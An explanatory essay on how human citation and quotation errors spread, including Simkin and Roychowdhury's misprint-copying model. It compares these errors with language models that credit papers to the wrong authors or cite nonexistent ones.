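# What human citation-copying errors reveal about language models that credit the wrong author

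## How references and quotations go wrong, and how a model names an author

A bibliographic reference identifies a published work by its authors, title, place of publication and year, so that readers can find the work and know whom to credit. People have always made mistakes in references. They misspell names, merge two works into one, and copy entries from other people's lists without opening the work. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write references too, and they sometimes credit papers to the wrong people or cite papers that do not exist. A model's error can look identical to a person's but may have a different cause. The cause matters in practice because cleaning up a bibliographic database will not correct a name that a model generated rather than copied.

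### What a reference asserts

A reference contains several claims: that a work with this title exists, that these people and nobody else wrote it, and that it appeared in this place in this year. A credited quotation contains two: that somebody wrote or said these words, and that the person named did so. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. If a reference has the right title but the wrong authors, readers will still find the paper but will credit the wrong people. *Misattribution* means naming the wrong person as the author of a work or the source of a quotation.

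Besides giving a reference, a writer who cites a work claims that it supports the citing sentence. When it doesn't, researchers who study the accuracy of medical papers call this a quotation error, even if no words are in quotation marks. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies covering some 32,000 quotations and found an error rate of 16.9%. Roughly half of the errors were major, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. A typical minor error reported "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as 42 patients. The rate has not improved since such studies began in the 1980s. Results vary widely between studies, and the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from 5% to 46%.

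That problem is serious, but the subject here is who wrote what. The two overlap in places. An author who cites a review article for a finding that the review took from an earlier study credits the reviewers with somebody else's work, and Baethge and Jergas put the rate of such secondary quotations at 5.3%. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, point out that when somebody misnumbers a reference list, a sentence ends up attached to a paper that may have nothing to do with it.

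### One paper, five broken references

In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) described an algorithm that is now a standard tool for training neural networks. A correct reference reads: Diederik P. Kingma and Jimmy Lei Ba, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 2015. The table shows five ways to get this reference wrong, all invented for illustration.

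| Error | How it might read | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Diederik P. Kigma and Jimmy Lei Ba. Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization. ICLR, 2015. | Somebody made a new mistake while writing the reference down. |
| Copied slip | The same entry, "Kigma" included, in a later paper by someone else. | The later author took the reference from the earlier paper's list and not from the work itself. |
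| Conflated reference | Diederik P. Kingma and Max Welling. Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization. ICLR, 2014. | The authors and year belong to another real paper, "Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes". |
| Phantom reference | Diederik P. Kingma and Jimmy Lei Ba. Momentum Schedules for Sparse Gradients. ICLR, 2016. | The work does not exist. |
| Misattributed quotation | "The hyper-parameters have intuitive interpretations and typically require little tuning" (Geoffrey Hinton) | The words come from the abstract by Kingma and Ba. |

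An original citation error and a copy of it look identical, but the pattern across many papers sometimes shows which errors were copied. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used identical misprints to estimate how many people cite papers they have not read. Wrong titles can be copied too. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a post on a Groningen blog, describes how psychologist Robert Rosenthal's 1979 article "The 'file drawer problem' and tolerance for null results" was miscited in a 2012 editorial as "An introduction to the file drawer problem". Another 21 papers then repeated the same wrong title. Zhang and Abernethy note that citation managers and digital records have made citation errors less common but may help existing ones spread.

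It can be hard to tell a conflated reference from a phantom one. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 references that the AI-detection company GPTZero had flagged in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One of them credits nine power engineers with a paper on stability controls. The nine did publish a paper together in 2020, but with a different title and page numbers. The reference could be a badly damaged version of the real one or a phantom with real names attached. Ansari counts it as partial corruption but concedes that the boundary with total fabrication can be ambiguous. Another of the 100 has a working preprint number, but it leads to a paper with a different title and different authors, so a reader who only checks that the link works would miss the error.

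### Errors in the list of authors

For the author list in particular, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, distinguish four errors. They drew their categories from faulty references in real manuscripts and used them to build a test for citation-checking software. Applied to *Adam*, the four look like this:

- Names added: Kingma, Ba and Welling.
- Names deleted: Kingma alone.
- Names altered: "K. P. Diederik and J. L. Ba", with a given name and a family name swapped. Misspellings and cut-off names belong here too.
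- Whole list fabricated: John Smith and Jane Doe.

A paper accepted at NeurIPS credited a nonexistent article on avatars to John Smith and Jane Doe. Real references also combine types of error. Ansari describes an entry for MuSR, a test of reasoning in language models, that omits two of the paper's authors, adds a researcher who was not one of them, and names the wrong conference.

How strictly to define an error is partly a matter of choice. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing-education research, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains demonstrably fabricated details, so a missing author alone does not qualify. Shi and colleagues list a deleted author among their errors, yet they instruct their automated judge to accept a truncated author list when the remaining surnames match. Some differences are not errors. The University of Amsterdam's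 repository files Kingma and Ba (2015) under "D.P. Kingma" and "L.J. Ba", while the paper has "Jimmy Lei Ba". Software that compares the names letter by letter would wrongly report an error.

All four types describe the error in the finished reference but don't identify its cause. "Kigma" is an altered name whether a tired author typed it or a model generated it. Shi and colleagues call every type a "hallucination", which suggests that a model made the error, but their real-world examples come from manuscripts whose authors may have made some of the mistakes themselves. Their test also doesn't show how often each error occurs, because the 1,000 author errors in its larger set came from deliberately editing accurate references.

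### How a language model writes a reference

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, usually a probable one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. If each word counts as one token, the probability that a model completes the title of *Adam* with the right authors is a product:

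P(Kingma and Ba | title) = P(Kingma | title) × P(and | title, Kingma) × P(Ba | title, Kingma and)

No step in this calculation looks up a stored record of the paper. Any correct names come out because training has set the network's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers, to make those names likely continuations. This is *recall from weights*. Suppose the model produces "Welling" after "Kingma and". Every later token depends on that name, so 2014, the year of the paper Kingma did write with Welling, becomes more probable. One wrong choice can therefore lead to a false but internally consistent reference. Ansari describes a similar drift, in which later tokens stay consistent with an initial error.

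Of the 100 flagged references, 66 were complete inventions. Ansari takes this as a sign that models generate references by next-token prediction rather than by retrieving real ones and corrupting them. That is right for models answering from their weights, but the count is weak evidence for it. The sample includes only references that a checking tool had failed to verify, and next-token prediction can produce a slightly damaged real reference just as well as an invented one.

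The weights get their values in two phases. In *pretraining*, developers have the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. That text includes reference lists, along with their mistakes. The pairing of *Adam* with Kingma and Ba appears very often, so it affects the weights much more than a pairing that occurs once. *Post-training* then adjusts the same weights using example answers and scores that people or other programs give to the model's output. It shapes the format of the model's answers, whether the model runs a search first, and whether it gives a name or reports that it can't supply one, which is called *abstention*.

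*Retrieval* adds documents to the model's input. Software runs a search and places the results before the model's answer, so the text the model continues may include the paper's own title page. The model can then copy the right names from that page. But it still generates one token at a time, and its weights still influence each token. The search may also have returned a different paper, or a page that is wrong.

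In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, with web search switched on. They asked each model for reference entries to 931 real papers, and the models searched in 97.4% of cases. The first author's surname was correct in 90.7% of entries, even though the request had already supplied that name. All the authors' surnames were correct in 79.6%. Among entries with the right first author but an incorrect full list, the most common error was leaving out co-authors, though over a quarter differed only in how names were written.

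Across all parts of the reference, the models got 92.7% of the details right for much-cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the drop as a sign that models rely heavily on memory even when search is available. That probably explains part of the drop, but search engines also index new papers less completely, so the figure reflects both weak memory and weak search. Their distinction between two kinds of wrong detail is more useful for finding causes. A *substituted* detail belongs to another real paper or version, which suggests that the model used the wrong record, while a *fabricated* detail has no source that anyone can find.

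### Telling the causes apart

When a person and a model seem to make the same mistake, there are three possible explanations. They may share a mechanism, so that the same condition, such as a half-remembered name, leads both to the error. The model may have inherited a human error from its training text or from a page it retrieved. Or the two errors may only look alike, with unrelated causes producing the same text.

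A faulty reference by itself seldom shows what caused the error. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of suspect references in AI survey papers, describes "chimeric" entries that attach a real contribution to authors, a title and a venue that do not belong with it. A language model could have produced these entries, but so could an author working from memory or a reference manager filled from a faulty source. The same invented co-authors appeared in different entries, which makes independent human slips less plausible but does not establish the cause.

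Errors that repeat exactly are better evidence. People who err independently seldom make identical errors, so a wrong name that recurs letter for letter points to copying. If a model gives that name, it probably inherited the error, provided that the wrong form was in circulation before the model's training ended or was on a page that it retrieved. The dates matter because a model can also repeat its own inventions. Ansari found one of the NeurIPS phantoms, an article supposedly called "Neuralrgb-d", in the reference list of an earlier preprint, and suggests that a model learned it there. It may have, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied the entry from the preprint by hand, or one model could have generated it for both papers.

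Checking whether errors depend on how often other texts mention the work also helps identify their cause. If the cause is weak memory, errors should cluster on seldom-mentioned works, in both people and models. If models inherit errors through training, the errors should tend to cluster on much-cited works, because a model is more likely to learn a misprint that appears many times, and only much-cited works collect many copies of one misprint. Typing slips should be equally likely for well-known and obscure works, since a typist can hit the wrong key in any name.

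Checking whether an error persists when the source is at hand can help identify its cause. An error of memory should disappear once a person has the title page on the desk or a model has it in its input. A transcription slip can survive because it happens during copying. An inherited error should disappear if the page is correct and return if the page carries the misprint. A correct page therefore can't distinguish inheritance from poor memory, and a page with a planted misprint can show only that a model is able to inherit an error. Researchers can easily run this experiment on a model by asking the same question hundreds of times with and without the page. They can't run it on authors who compiled their reference lists decades ago, so they have to rely on the errors those authors left in print.

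## Copied references and what repeated misprints prove

In late 2002 Simkin and Roychowdhury, two electrical engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked up a famous physics paper in a citation database. J. M. Kosterlitz and D. J. Thouless had published it in 1973 in the *Journal of Physics C*, volume 6, starting on page 1181. The database listed 4,301 citations to it, and 196 of them had the wrong volume, page or year. Those 196 contained only 45 different misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded that most of the people who cited the paper wrongly had copied the reference, error included, from somebody else's reference list.

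They also used a mathematical model to estimate how many people had copied the reference without an error, because a correctly copied reference looks the same as one written from the original paper. From the model, they concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists. The evidence for copying is good, but it is much weaker evidence that scientists don't read what they cite, though the press reported it as proof of that.

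### From repeated errors to a share of copiers

Let T be the total number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints among them. Everybody who repeated an existing misprint presumably copied it, which makes T − D = 151 copiers. Simkin and Roychowdhury presume the other 45 authors innocent and count them as having consulted the original. The share who consulted the original, R, is then:

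R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

This estimate covers only the people who got the reference wrong. It also treats every new misprint as coming from someone who had the original at hand, although a copier can mistype a number too. Simkin and Roychowdhury avoid both problems in *An introduction to the theory of citing*. On average, each of the 45 misprints reappeared (196 − 45)/45 ≈ 3.4 times. Copiers don't know whether the entry in front of them is right, so correct entries should be copied as often as incorrect ones. Each entry taken from the original therefore leads to about 3.4 copies on average, including copies of copies. Entries taken from the original then make up 1/(1 + 3.4) ≈ 0.23 of all citations, the same figure as before.

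### A model of how misprints spread

The full model adds one citation at a time. Each new citer comes across the reference in a paper that already cites the work, or in the work itself. With probability R the citer takes the details from the original, and with probability 1 − R the citer copies the entry. Either way, the citer makes a new slip with probability M. The probability that a citer copies an entry without adding an error is therefore:

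α = (1 − R)(1 − M)

Let N be the number of citations so far and n(K) the number of distinct misprints that have appeared exactly K times. Each new slip adds one to n(1). When somebody faithfully copies a misprint that had appeared only once, n(1) falls by one, because that misprint has now appeared twice. A copier lands on such a misprint with probability n(1)/N, so on average:

dn(1)/dN = M − α · n(1)/N

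Misprints that have appeared K times account for K · n(K) of the N citations. For K greater than 1, the equation is:

dn(K)/dN = α · [(K − 1) · n(K − 1) − K · n(K)] / N

The first term in the brackets represents misprints going from K − 1 appearances to K, and the second represents misprints going from K to K + 1. A misprint's chance of being the next one copied is proportional to the number of papers it already appears in, so a misprint in 20 papers is 20 times as likely to be copied next as a misprint in a single paper.

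After many citations, each n(K) grows in proportion to N. Replacing the derivatives with n(K)/N gives the ratio between neighbouring counts:

n(K + 1)/n(K) = K / (K + 1 + 1/α)

For large K this is a power law:

n(K) ∝ K^(−γ), with γ = 1 + 1/α

If R is 0.22 and M is 0.01, the exponent γ is about 2.3, so misprints that appear 20 times should be about a fifth as common as misprints that appear 10 times. The observed exponent for the Kosterlitz-Thouless paper is close to 2. Simkin and Roychowdhury don't use the exponent to estimate R, because the exponent hardly varies with R when R is small, and some of their fitted curves would imply a negative R.

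The total number of misprints is a better guide. T grows by one whenever a citer makes a new slip or faithfully copies an old one:

dT/dN = M + α · T/N

In the long run T/N settles at M/(1 − α), which equals M/(R + M − RM). New slips accumulate at the rate M, so D = N · M. Substituting D/N for M and solving for R gives:

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

For the Kosterlitz-Thouless paper this is:

R = (45/196) × (4,301 − 196)/(4,301 − 45) ≈ 0.230 × 0.965 ≈ 0.22

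Misprints are rare, so the second factor is close to 1 and the crude estimate was nearly right. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury applied the formula to twelve high-profile papers. The lowest value of R was 0.11, for a 1974 paper by K. G. Wilson whose citations contained 263 misprints, 32 of them distinct. The highest was 0.58, for a 1978 paper by M. J. Feigenbaum whose citations contained 36 misprints, 21 of them distinct.

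### The finite-size correction and the joint estimate

The formula assumes that T/N has already settled. Early on it can't have, because the first entry is the paper itself, which is correct, and the first citers have few misprints to copy. Starting the equation for T from one correct citation gives:

T/N = [M/(1 − α)] × [1 − 1/N^(1 − α)]

This equation has to be solved for R numerically. For the Kosterlitz-Thouless paper, R falls from 0.22 to 0.17. The equation has no solution for Wilson's 1974 paper, because it predicts at most 239 misprints even if nobody had consulted the original, and there were 263. Simkin and Roychowdhury attribute this to chance. When they simulated that paper's citations with R = 0.2, nearly 5% of a million runs produced 263 misprints or more.

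Simkin and Roychowdhury used the same kind of simulation to estimate R for every paper. They placed the observed number of distinct misprints at random among the citations and had later citers either copy an earlier citation or consult the original. They then counted how often each value of R reproduced the observed total number of misprints. The median estimates ranged from 10% to 49%, with 15% for the Kosterlitz-Thouless paper. Pooling all twelve papers gave a median of 18% and a 95% probability that R is below 34%.

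The pooled figure of 18% assumes that R is the same for every paper. The separate estimates differ by a factor of almost five, but Simkin and Roychowdhury tested the assumption and found that chance could easily produce differences this large if R were 0.2 for every paper. With only twelve papers, though, the test could miss real differences, so the 18% is best treated as a rough average.

The 80% figure is also an average for famous papers, since others collect too few misprints to analyse. Someone who cites an obscure paper is less likely to have found it in a reference list and more likely to have found the paper itself. When Simkin and Roychowdhury add this to the model, they estimate that about four of the ten citers of a paper cited ten times have consulted it. Across papers in the journal *Physical Review D*, the average share of citers who consulted the paper is about a third. These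 estimates are extrapolated from the model, but they show that "80% of citers copy" shouldn't be applied to papers in general.

### Could the same misprint arise without copying?

Some mistakes are easier to make than others. A tired typist is more likely to drop a digit from 1181 than to write 9402. In their first paper Simkin and Roychowdhury ignored this and treated all 10,000 four-digit numbers as equally likely. When a critic objected, they sorted the misprints by type. About two thirds of the distinct misprints were one of these:

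- one wrong digit in the volume, page or year
- one missing or extra digit in the volume or page
- two neighbouring digits of the page number in the wrong order

Most of the rest combined such slips. A few were correct except for a completely different page number, which the citer had probably taken from the next entry in the list being copied.

A typical reference can be mistyped in more than fifty of these simple ways. If one of these slips had a probability of 1 in 50, we would expect it about four times among 196 misprints, but the most common one appeared 78 times. For chance to explain that, a single slip would need a probability of 78/196, or about 0.4. Simkin and Roychowdhury call this extremely unlikely, which is correct if people type the reference independently.

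A database is more likely than independent authors to repeat the same misprint. Johannes Stegmann (2002), of a medical library at the Free University of Berlin, pointed out on a mailing list that the misprint found 78 times was page "118", the correct number without its last digit. He found five of the citing papers online. Two had printed the error, but three had printed 1181, so the database had introduced the mistake in those three. Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 supposedly misprinted citations against the articles. The error was in print in 72 of them. The other 16 had been printed correctly, and Simkin and Roychowdhury dismiss this 18% as noise.

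That reply assumes database errors are spread evenly, which they may not be. If the people or software entering the data often cut off the last digit, their errors would repeat one misprint and look just like copying. Stegmann's sample of five is too small to show how often this happened. But if the database caused all 78, the remaining 118 misprints would include 44 distinct ones, a ratio of 0.37 instead of 0.23. That would raise the estimate of R considerably but still leave a lot of repetition to explain. Database errors are a real problem more generally. *Impact Factor* (2012), a critique of journal rankings, shows errors in Web of Science records that look like data-entry mistakes, alongside others that reproduce what authors wrote.

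Authors also repeat their own errors, so Simkin and Roychowdhury checked how many of the identical errors among the 196 misprinted citations came from papers with an author in common. Counting each such group as a single error removes 39 repeats and leaves 45 distinct misprints among 157, or 29%. Alternatively, 11 of the repeats came from the people who first made the error, and counting those as readers gives 56/196, also 29%. Both figures are upper bounds from the simple ratio. Simkin and Roychowdhury didn't rework the full model to allow for shared authors.

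*Dissemination network of referencing errors* (Liang and Zhong, 2023) reports a more extreme case. Between 1999 and 2007, thirteen papers with at least one author in common all gave the same wrong volume and page for a famous biochemistry paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury also repeated an error of their own. The text of *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* refers to "Moed and Vries", though the reference list correctly has Vriens, and *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) has the same "Vries" in its text. They probably reused their own paragraph, and the repetition isn't evidence that they hadn't read Moed and Vriens.

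### Copying a reference and not reading the work

Muir (2002) wrote in the *New Scientist* article *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters* that most scientists "do not bother to read the original". *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on software for checking manuscripts, still describes the 70–90% as copied without reading.

Princeton CITP's blog post *Sloppy Science* immediately objected that copying a misprint doesn't prove that someone hadn't read the paper. Its author had often read a paper on one day and looked up the bibliographic details elsewhere on another. A typo picked up that way shows only where the reference came from.

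Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rigorously prove that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper. They call it the most natural assumption and ask critics for data instead of anecdotes. They also argue that before the internet, copying a reference from a list took about as much effort as copying it from the paper itself, so a reader with the paper at hand had little reason to use the list. They add that anybody who used a misprinted reference to find the original would probably have noticed the misprint. These arguments are reasonable for people who have the paper in front of them, but they don't apply to somebody who read it in a library two years earlier and now needs the page number.

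Their definition of a reader is also a problem, because it includes anybody who took the reference from a trusted source, such as a well-maintained database, whether or not that person read the paper. So R is the share of citers who took the details from a reliable source, and it can overstate or understate the share who read the paper. A researcher writing in *Discover* admits to citing papers without reading even the abstract, after searching for a title that seemed to support the point. If the search engine's details were correct, this person would count as a reader.

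In at least one documented case, someone who had read a source still copied another writer's reference to it. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced a passage from José Ortega y Gasset's *The Revolt of the Masses* through the literature on citation analysis. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole had quoted it with three small changes, including an unmarked cut of several sentences, and gave the pages as 84–85 instead of 110–111. Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, cited the right pages in one article and gave the chapter title, which no other reference included, so Garfield had almost certainly opened the book. In a later article, Garfield repeated the Coles' wrong pages.

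The same case also contains good evidence that some people didn't look at the book. Seven articles reprinted the passage, and six of them kept all three changes. People copying separately from the book would be unlikely to leave out exactly the same sentences. Repeated errors about a work's content are generally better evidence of whether people read it than repeated errors in its page number. *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) describes a study by Stang and colleagues of citations to a commentary that criticised a scale for rating medical studies. In 98% of the indirect quotations, the citing authors presented the commentary as support for using the scale. Stang and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of these authors had not read it.

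Such extreme results are unusual. Wakeling and colleagues asked 2,648 researchers to judge how someone else had cited their work, and the researchers found 16.6% of the citations inaccurate, close to the rate that Baethge and Jergas found in medicine. If four out of five citers hadn't read the work, they must usually have found an accurate description of it elsewhere. This is possible, since *Citation sentence reuse behavior of scientists* (2017) found about 26,000 computer-science articles with at least one citation sentence that matched a sentence in another paper word for word. These authors had copied the description of the work along with the reference, though some may have been reusing their own sentences.

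Surveys measure reading more directly, though people may not want to admit that they skipped it. In *Literature practices*, Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019) surveyed psychologists and education researchers and found that 32% had cited something at second hand in a recent article and 77% hadn't read all their sources in full. These are percentages of authors, not references, so the 77% includes anyone who skimmed even one paper. Only 27% of the people contacted took part, and those with worse habits may have been less likely to respond.

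In the largest survey, *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues asked 9,380 authors about two references each from their own papers. Respondents said that 54% of the references had little or no influence on their research. Times Higher Education's *Academics cite work 'they don't know particularly well'* covered an earlier version of the research, in which authors knew around 40% of the articles they cited only "slightly well" or "not well". That is half of the 80% in the headlines, and closer to the guess of a physicist quoted in ORI's *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), who had studied citation statistics and thought that about 50% of citers read the original.

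Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that authors know highly cited papers better than lightly cited ones, while the misprint studies found very high rates of copying for some of the most cited papers in physics. These findings can both be true if many physicists had read Kosterlitz and Thouless but still copied the reference from another paper's list. That probably happens at least sometimes with a paper that everyone in the field knows. Some people who copy a reference certainly haven't read the paper, and some couldn't have, because it doesn't exist. For example, *sciwrite-lint* mentions a fabricated reference that appeared in 16 papers. But we can't tell from the misprints how many copiers had read the paper they cited.

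### What reference managers changed

Simkin and Roychowdhury's data come mostly from papers whose authors, or their secretaries, typed the references. Many authors now use a reference manager, a program such as EndNote or Zotero that imports a record from a publisher's website or a database and formats it. An author who imports a record doesn't mistype the page number. Simkin and Roychowdhury consider a version of their model that fits this case. In it, copiers paste the entry, and only people working from the original make new misprints. The correction factor then disappears, and R equals D/T on average.

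The bigger change is that people now copy imported records. Two authors who import the same faulty record will make the same error even if neither has seen the other's paper, and they may both have read the work carefully. In *Testing Our Foundations*, coders found that some apparent errors in published references were discrepancies in the metadata of the publisher, ACM, and they needed a separate category for them.

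Reference managers also store entries, so an author who imports an error once can repeat it in later papers. As authors import more references and type fewer, dropped and swapped digits should become rarer, and identical errors across a whole record should become more common. Repeated errors would still be a sign of copying, but they would reveal even less about whether the citing author had read the paper than they did in 2002.

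### The ratio of distinct to total errors

The method directly measures D/T, the number of distinct errors divided by the total number of errors. The ratio is 1 if every error is new, and it falls as people repeat existing errors more often. Simkin and Roychowdhury accidentally found a large dataset for this when they discovered that 5,735 of the "papers" in a database of citations to *Physical Review D* were misprinted references to real papers. These misprints accounted for 17,382 citations. Liang and Zhong provide counts for the two most cited papers in the world, Lowry et al. (1951) and Laemmli (1970).

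| Errors in references to | Distinct | Total | D/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosterlitz and Thouless | 45 | 196 | 0.23 |
| All twelve papers in Simkin and Roychowdhury | 248 | 914 | 0.27 |
| *Physical Review D* papers | 5,735 | 17,382 | 0.33 |
| Lowry, wrong volume or page or both | 649 | 1,678 | 0.39 |
| Laemmli, wrong volume or page or both | 559 | 16,622 | 0.03 |
| Lowry, both wrong | 370 | 665 | 0.56 |
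| Laemmli, both wrong | 225 | 463 | 0.49 |

The ratio D/T depends on how often people cite a paper as well as how often they copy citations. When R is small, the model predicts that T/D is about the natural logarithm of N, because an early misprint has more time to spread in a larger literature. For a paper with 4,301 citations, D/T would be about 0.12 even if nobody consulted the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury warn that the simple ratio can therefore make highly cited papers look less read than they are. A fair comparison requires papers with similar numbers of citations, or the full formula.

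Laemmli's ratio of 0.03 is too low even for that. The paper had about 224,000 citations in 2012, and the model gives a minimum ratio of about 0.08 for that many. Either an early misprint spread unusually far, or something besides copying produced identical errors. The breakdown suggests errors in a single number, since 8,764 of the errors combine the correct volume with one of just 49 wrong page numbers. Many authors may have made the same easy mistake independently, or a database may have introduced it.

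Liang and Zhong avoid this problem by looking mainly at references where both the volume and the page are wrong. Lowry's paper is in volume 193 and starts on page 265. There are 27 ways to get exactly one digit of a three-digit number wrong, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 ways to do it in both numbers, and far more if several digits are wrong. Two authors are very unlikely to make the same double error by chance. For these errors the two papers have similar ratios, 0.56 and 0.49, even though their overall ratios differ more than tenfold.

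A low ratio of double errors is therefore good evidence of a common source, but it doesn't identify the source, which could be another paper, a database record or, if the errors come from a language model, possibly its training text. To trace the copying, Liang and Zhong drew networks of the papers that shared an error. In eight of the ten networks for Lowry's paper, at least one paper cited another that contained the same error, which suggests where its authors found the reference. In a ninth, all the papers had an author in common. The remaining network contains 17 papers that place Lowry's article in volume 243, page 1331. None of them cites another, and Liang and Zhong guessed that the later authors had copied the reference from an earlier paper without citing it.

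## Do models repeat the errors people made?

Language models learn some human errors from their training text. Whether a model repeats a particular error probably depends on how often the error appeared there compared with the correct version. Correct references nearly always outnumber misprinted ones, but the false author of a famous saying can appear far more often than the true one. Models should therefore repeat popular misattributions more readily than misprints. The limited evidence mostly fits this prediction, but it consists of experiments on small models and a handful of answers from older chatbots, and the best-documented inherited error is not an attribution.

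### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, but the phrase has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers. A Russian chemist pointed it out in one of them in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where researchers discuss published work. Software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found it in several more, most of which had authors from Iran, according to Retraction Watch, which reports on retracted papers. Magazinov suspected that the phrase came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. In that article, "vegetative" is in the left column, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page joins them.

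In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the error to scans of two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also found what looks like a separate origin in translation. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in English captions and abstracts, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Readers of the Retraction Watch article suggested the same explanation. If it is right, a scanning error and a translation error independently produced the same phrase.

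To find out whether models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently added "vegetative electron microscopy", but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of GPT-3.5, the phrase accounted for the 17 most likely completions, which were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers named CommonCrawl, a vast archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

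These tests are good evidence that models can learn a human or scanning error and keep it for several generations, but weaker evidence about where the error came from. GPT-3 had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of the rare text in their training data, so the difference in size could explain the result just as well as the difference in data. BERT is a poor comparison because it fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

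The prompts also came from the papers whose scans contained the fault, so a model that completes one with the phrase may just be reproducing the scanned page. To show that models put the phrase into new papers, researchers would have to ask them to write about microscopy and count how often it appeared. The phrase did become more common in the 2020s, but authors could have copied it from one another or repeated the mistranslation. People certainly helped it persist. The publisher Elsevier told Retraction Watch that its editor was content with the phrase as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", and only later issued a correction.

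A model's training data usually contains more evidence against a wrong author than against a wrong phrase. Every correct reference to a paper makes the right author's name more probable, while few texts show how the garbled sentence in the scan should continue.

### Are old reference errors too rare to learn?

Librarian Aaron Tay doubts that models learn phantom references from people. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) argues that such errors make up a tiny fraction of the training text, far too little to influence a model's output reliably. Tay hadn't seen anyone test this and suggested checking whether phantom references known to predate language models turn up in model output more often than their base rate in the literature. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

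Rarity alone doesn't determine whether a model will repeat a phantom reference, because even the correct references that models reproduce are each a tiny fraction of the training text. The outcome depends on what else appeared in the same context. When somebody asks a model for papers about a subject, there are many real papers it could name, so it will seldom name the phantom. But once it has written the first half of the phantom's title, there may be no real title that continues the same way. Tay's experiment should therefore have two parts, one that asks for papers on the subject and one that supplies the start of the phantom title, because a model might repeat the phantom only in the second.

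Comparing a model's output with the base rate can also miss inherited errors, because a model that reproduced its training text in exact proportion would produce a phantom reference at its base rate, not above it. A better control would be a set of equally plausible phantoms that had never appeared in print, since a model may arrive at a printed phantom by chance. If the model produced the printed phantoms much more often than the unprinted ones, it probably learned them from its training text.

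The phantoms would have to be old, because errors now also spread from models to the web. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) documents names that models habitually give to invented characters, such as Gemini's "Aris Thorne". Web pages already present such characters as real academics, and a later model could learn the names from those pages.

### When a wrong version wins

Simkin and Roychowdhury's counts allow a rough prediction of how often a model would repeat a misprint, though nobody has tested this. In the database, about 95% of the citations to Kosterlitz and Thouless's paper were correct, and 1.8% had the most common misprint, page 118. A model that learned these proportions exactly would give the correct page about 53 times the probability of the misprint. If it always picked the most probable continuation, it would never produce the misprint.

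Software often picks at random instead, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly it favours probable continuations. It replaces each probability p(x) with:

P(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

The sum covers all possible continuations. When T is 1, the probabilities don't change. When T is below 1, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. The table shows how often a model would give a false version if it had learned the proportions in its training text perfectly and treated the whole answer as a single choice between one true and one false version.

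| False version's share of training text | Output at T = 1 | Output at T = 0.7 | Most probable answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (page 118) | 1.8% | 0.33% | Never |
| 40% | 40% | 36% | Never |
| 60% | 60% | 64% | Always |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | Always |

A model can favor a false version that appears in less than half of the relevant text if the true version takes several forms. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that false continuations can become more probable than correct ones when the correct facts are rare or inconsistently expressed. This is a particular problem with sayings, because the false version usually gives one famous name, while the true version may give an obscure name, several possible names, or a statement that nobody knows who said it.

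Real models don't learn proportions perfectly, but experiments suggest that they do tend to favor the more common answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. In one set of experiments, all the incorrect solutions followed the same false rule. When correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, the models showed no preference for the correct ones. When 60% of the solutions were incorrect, the models ranked the incorrect solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs, and when 80% were incorrect, they did so in 90%.

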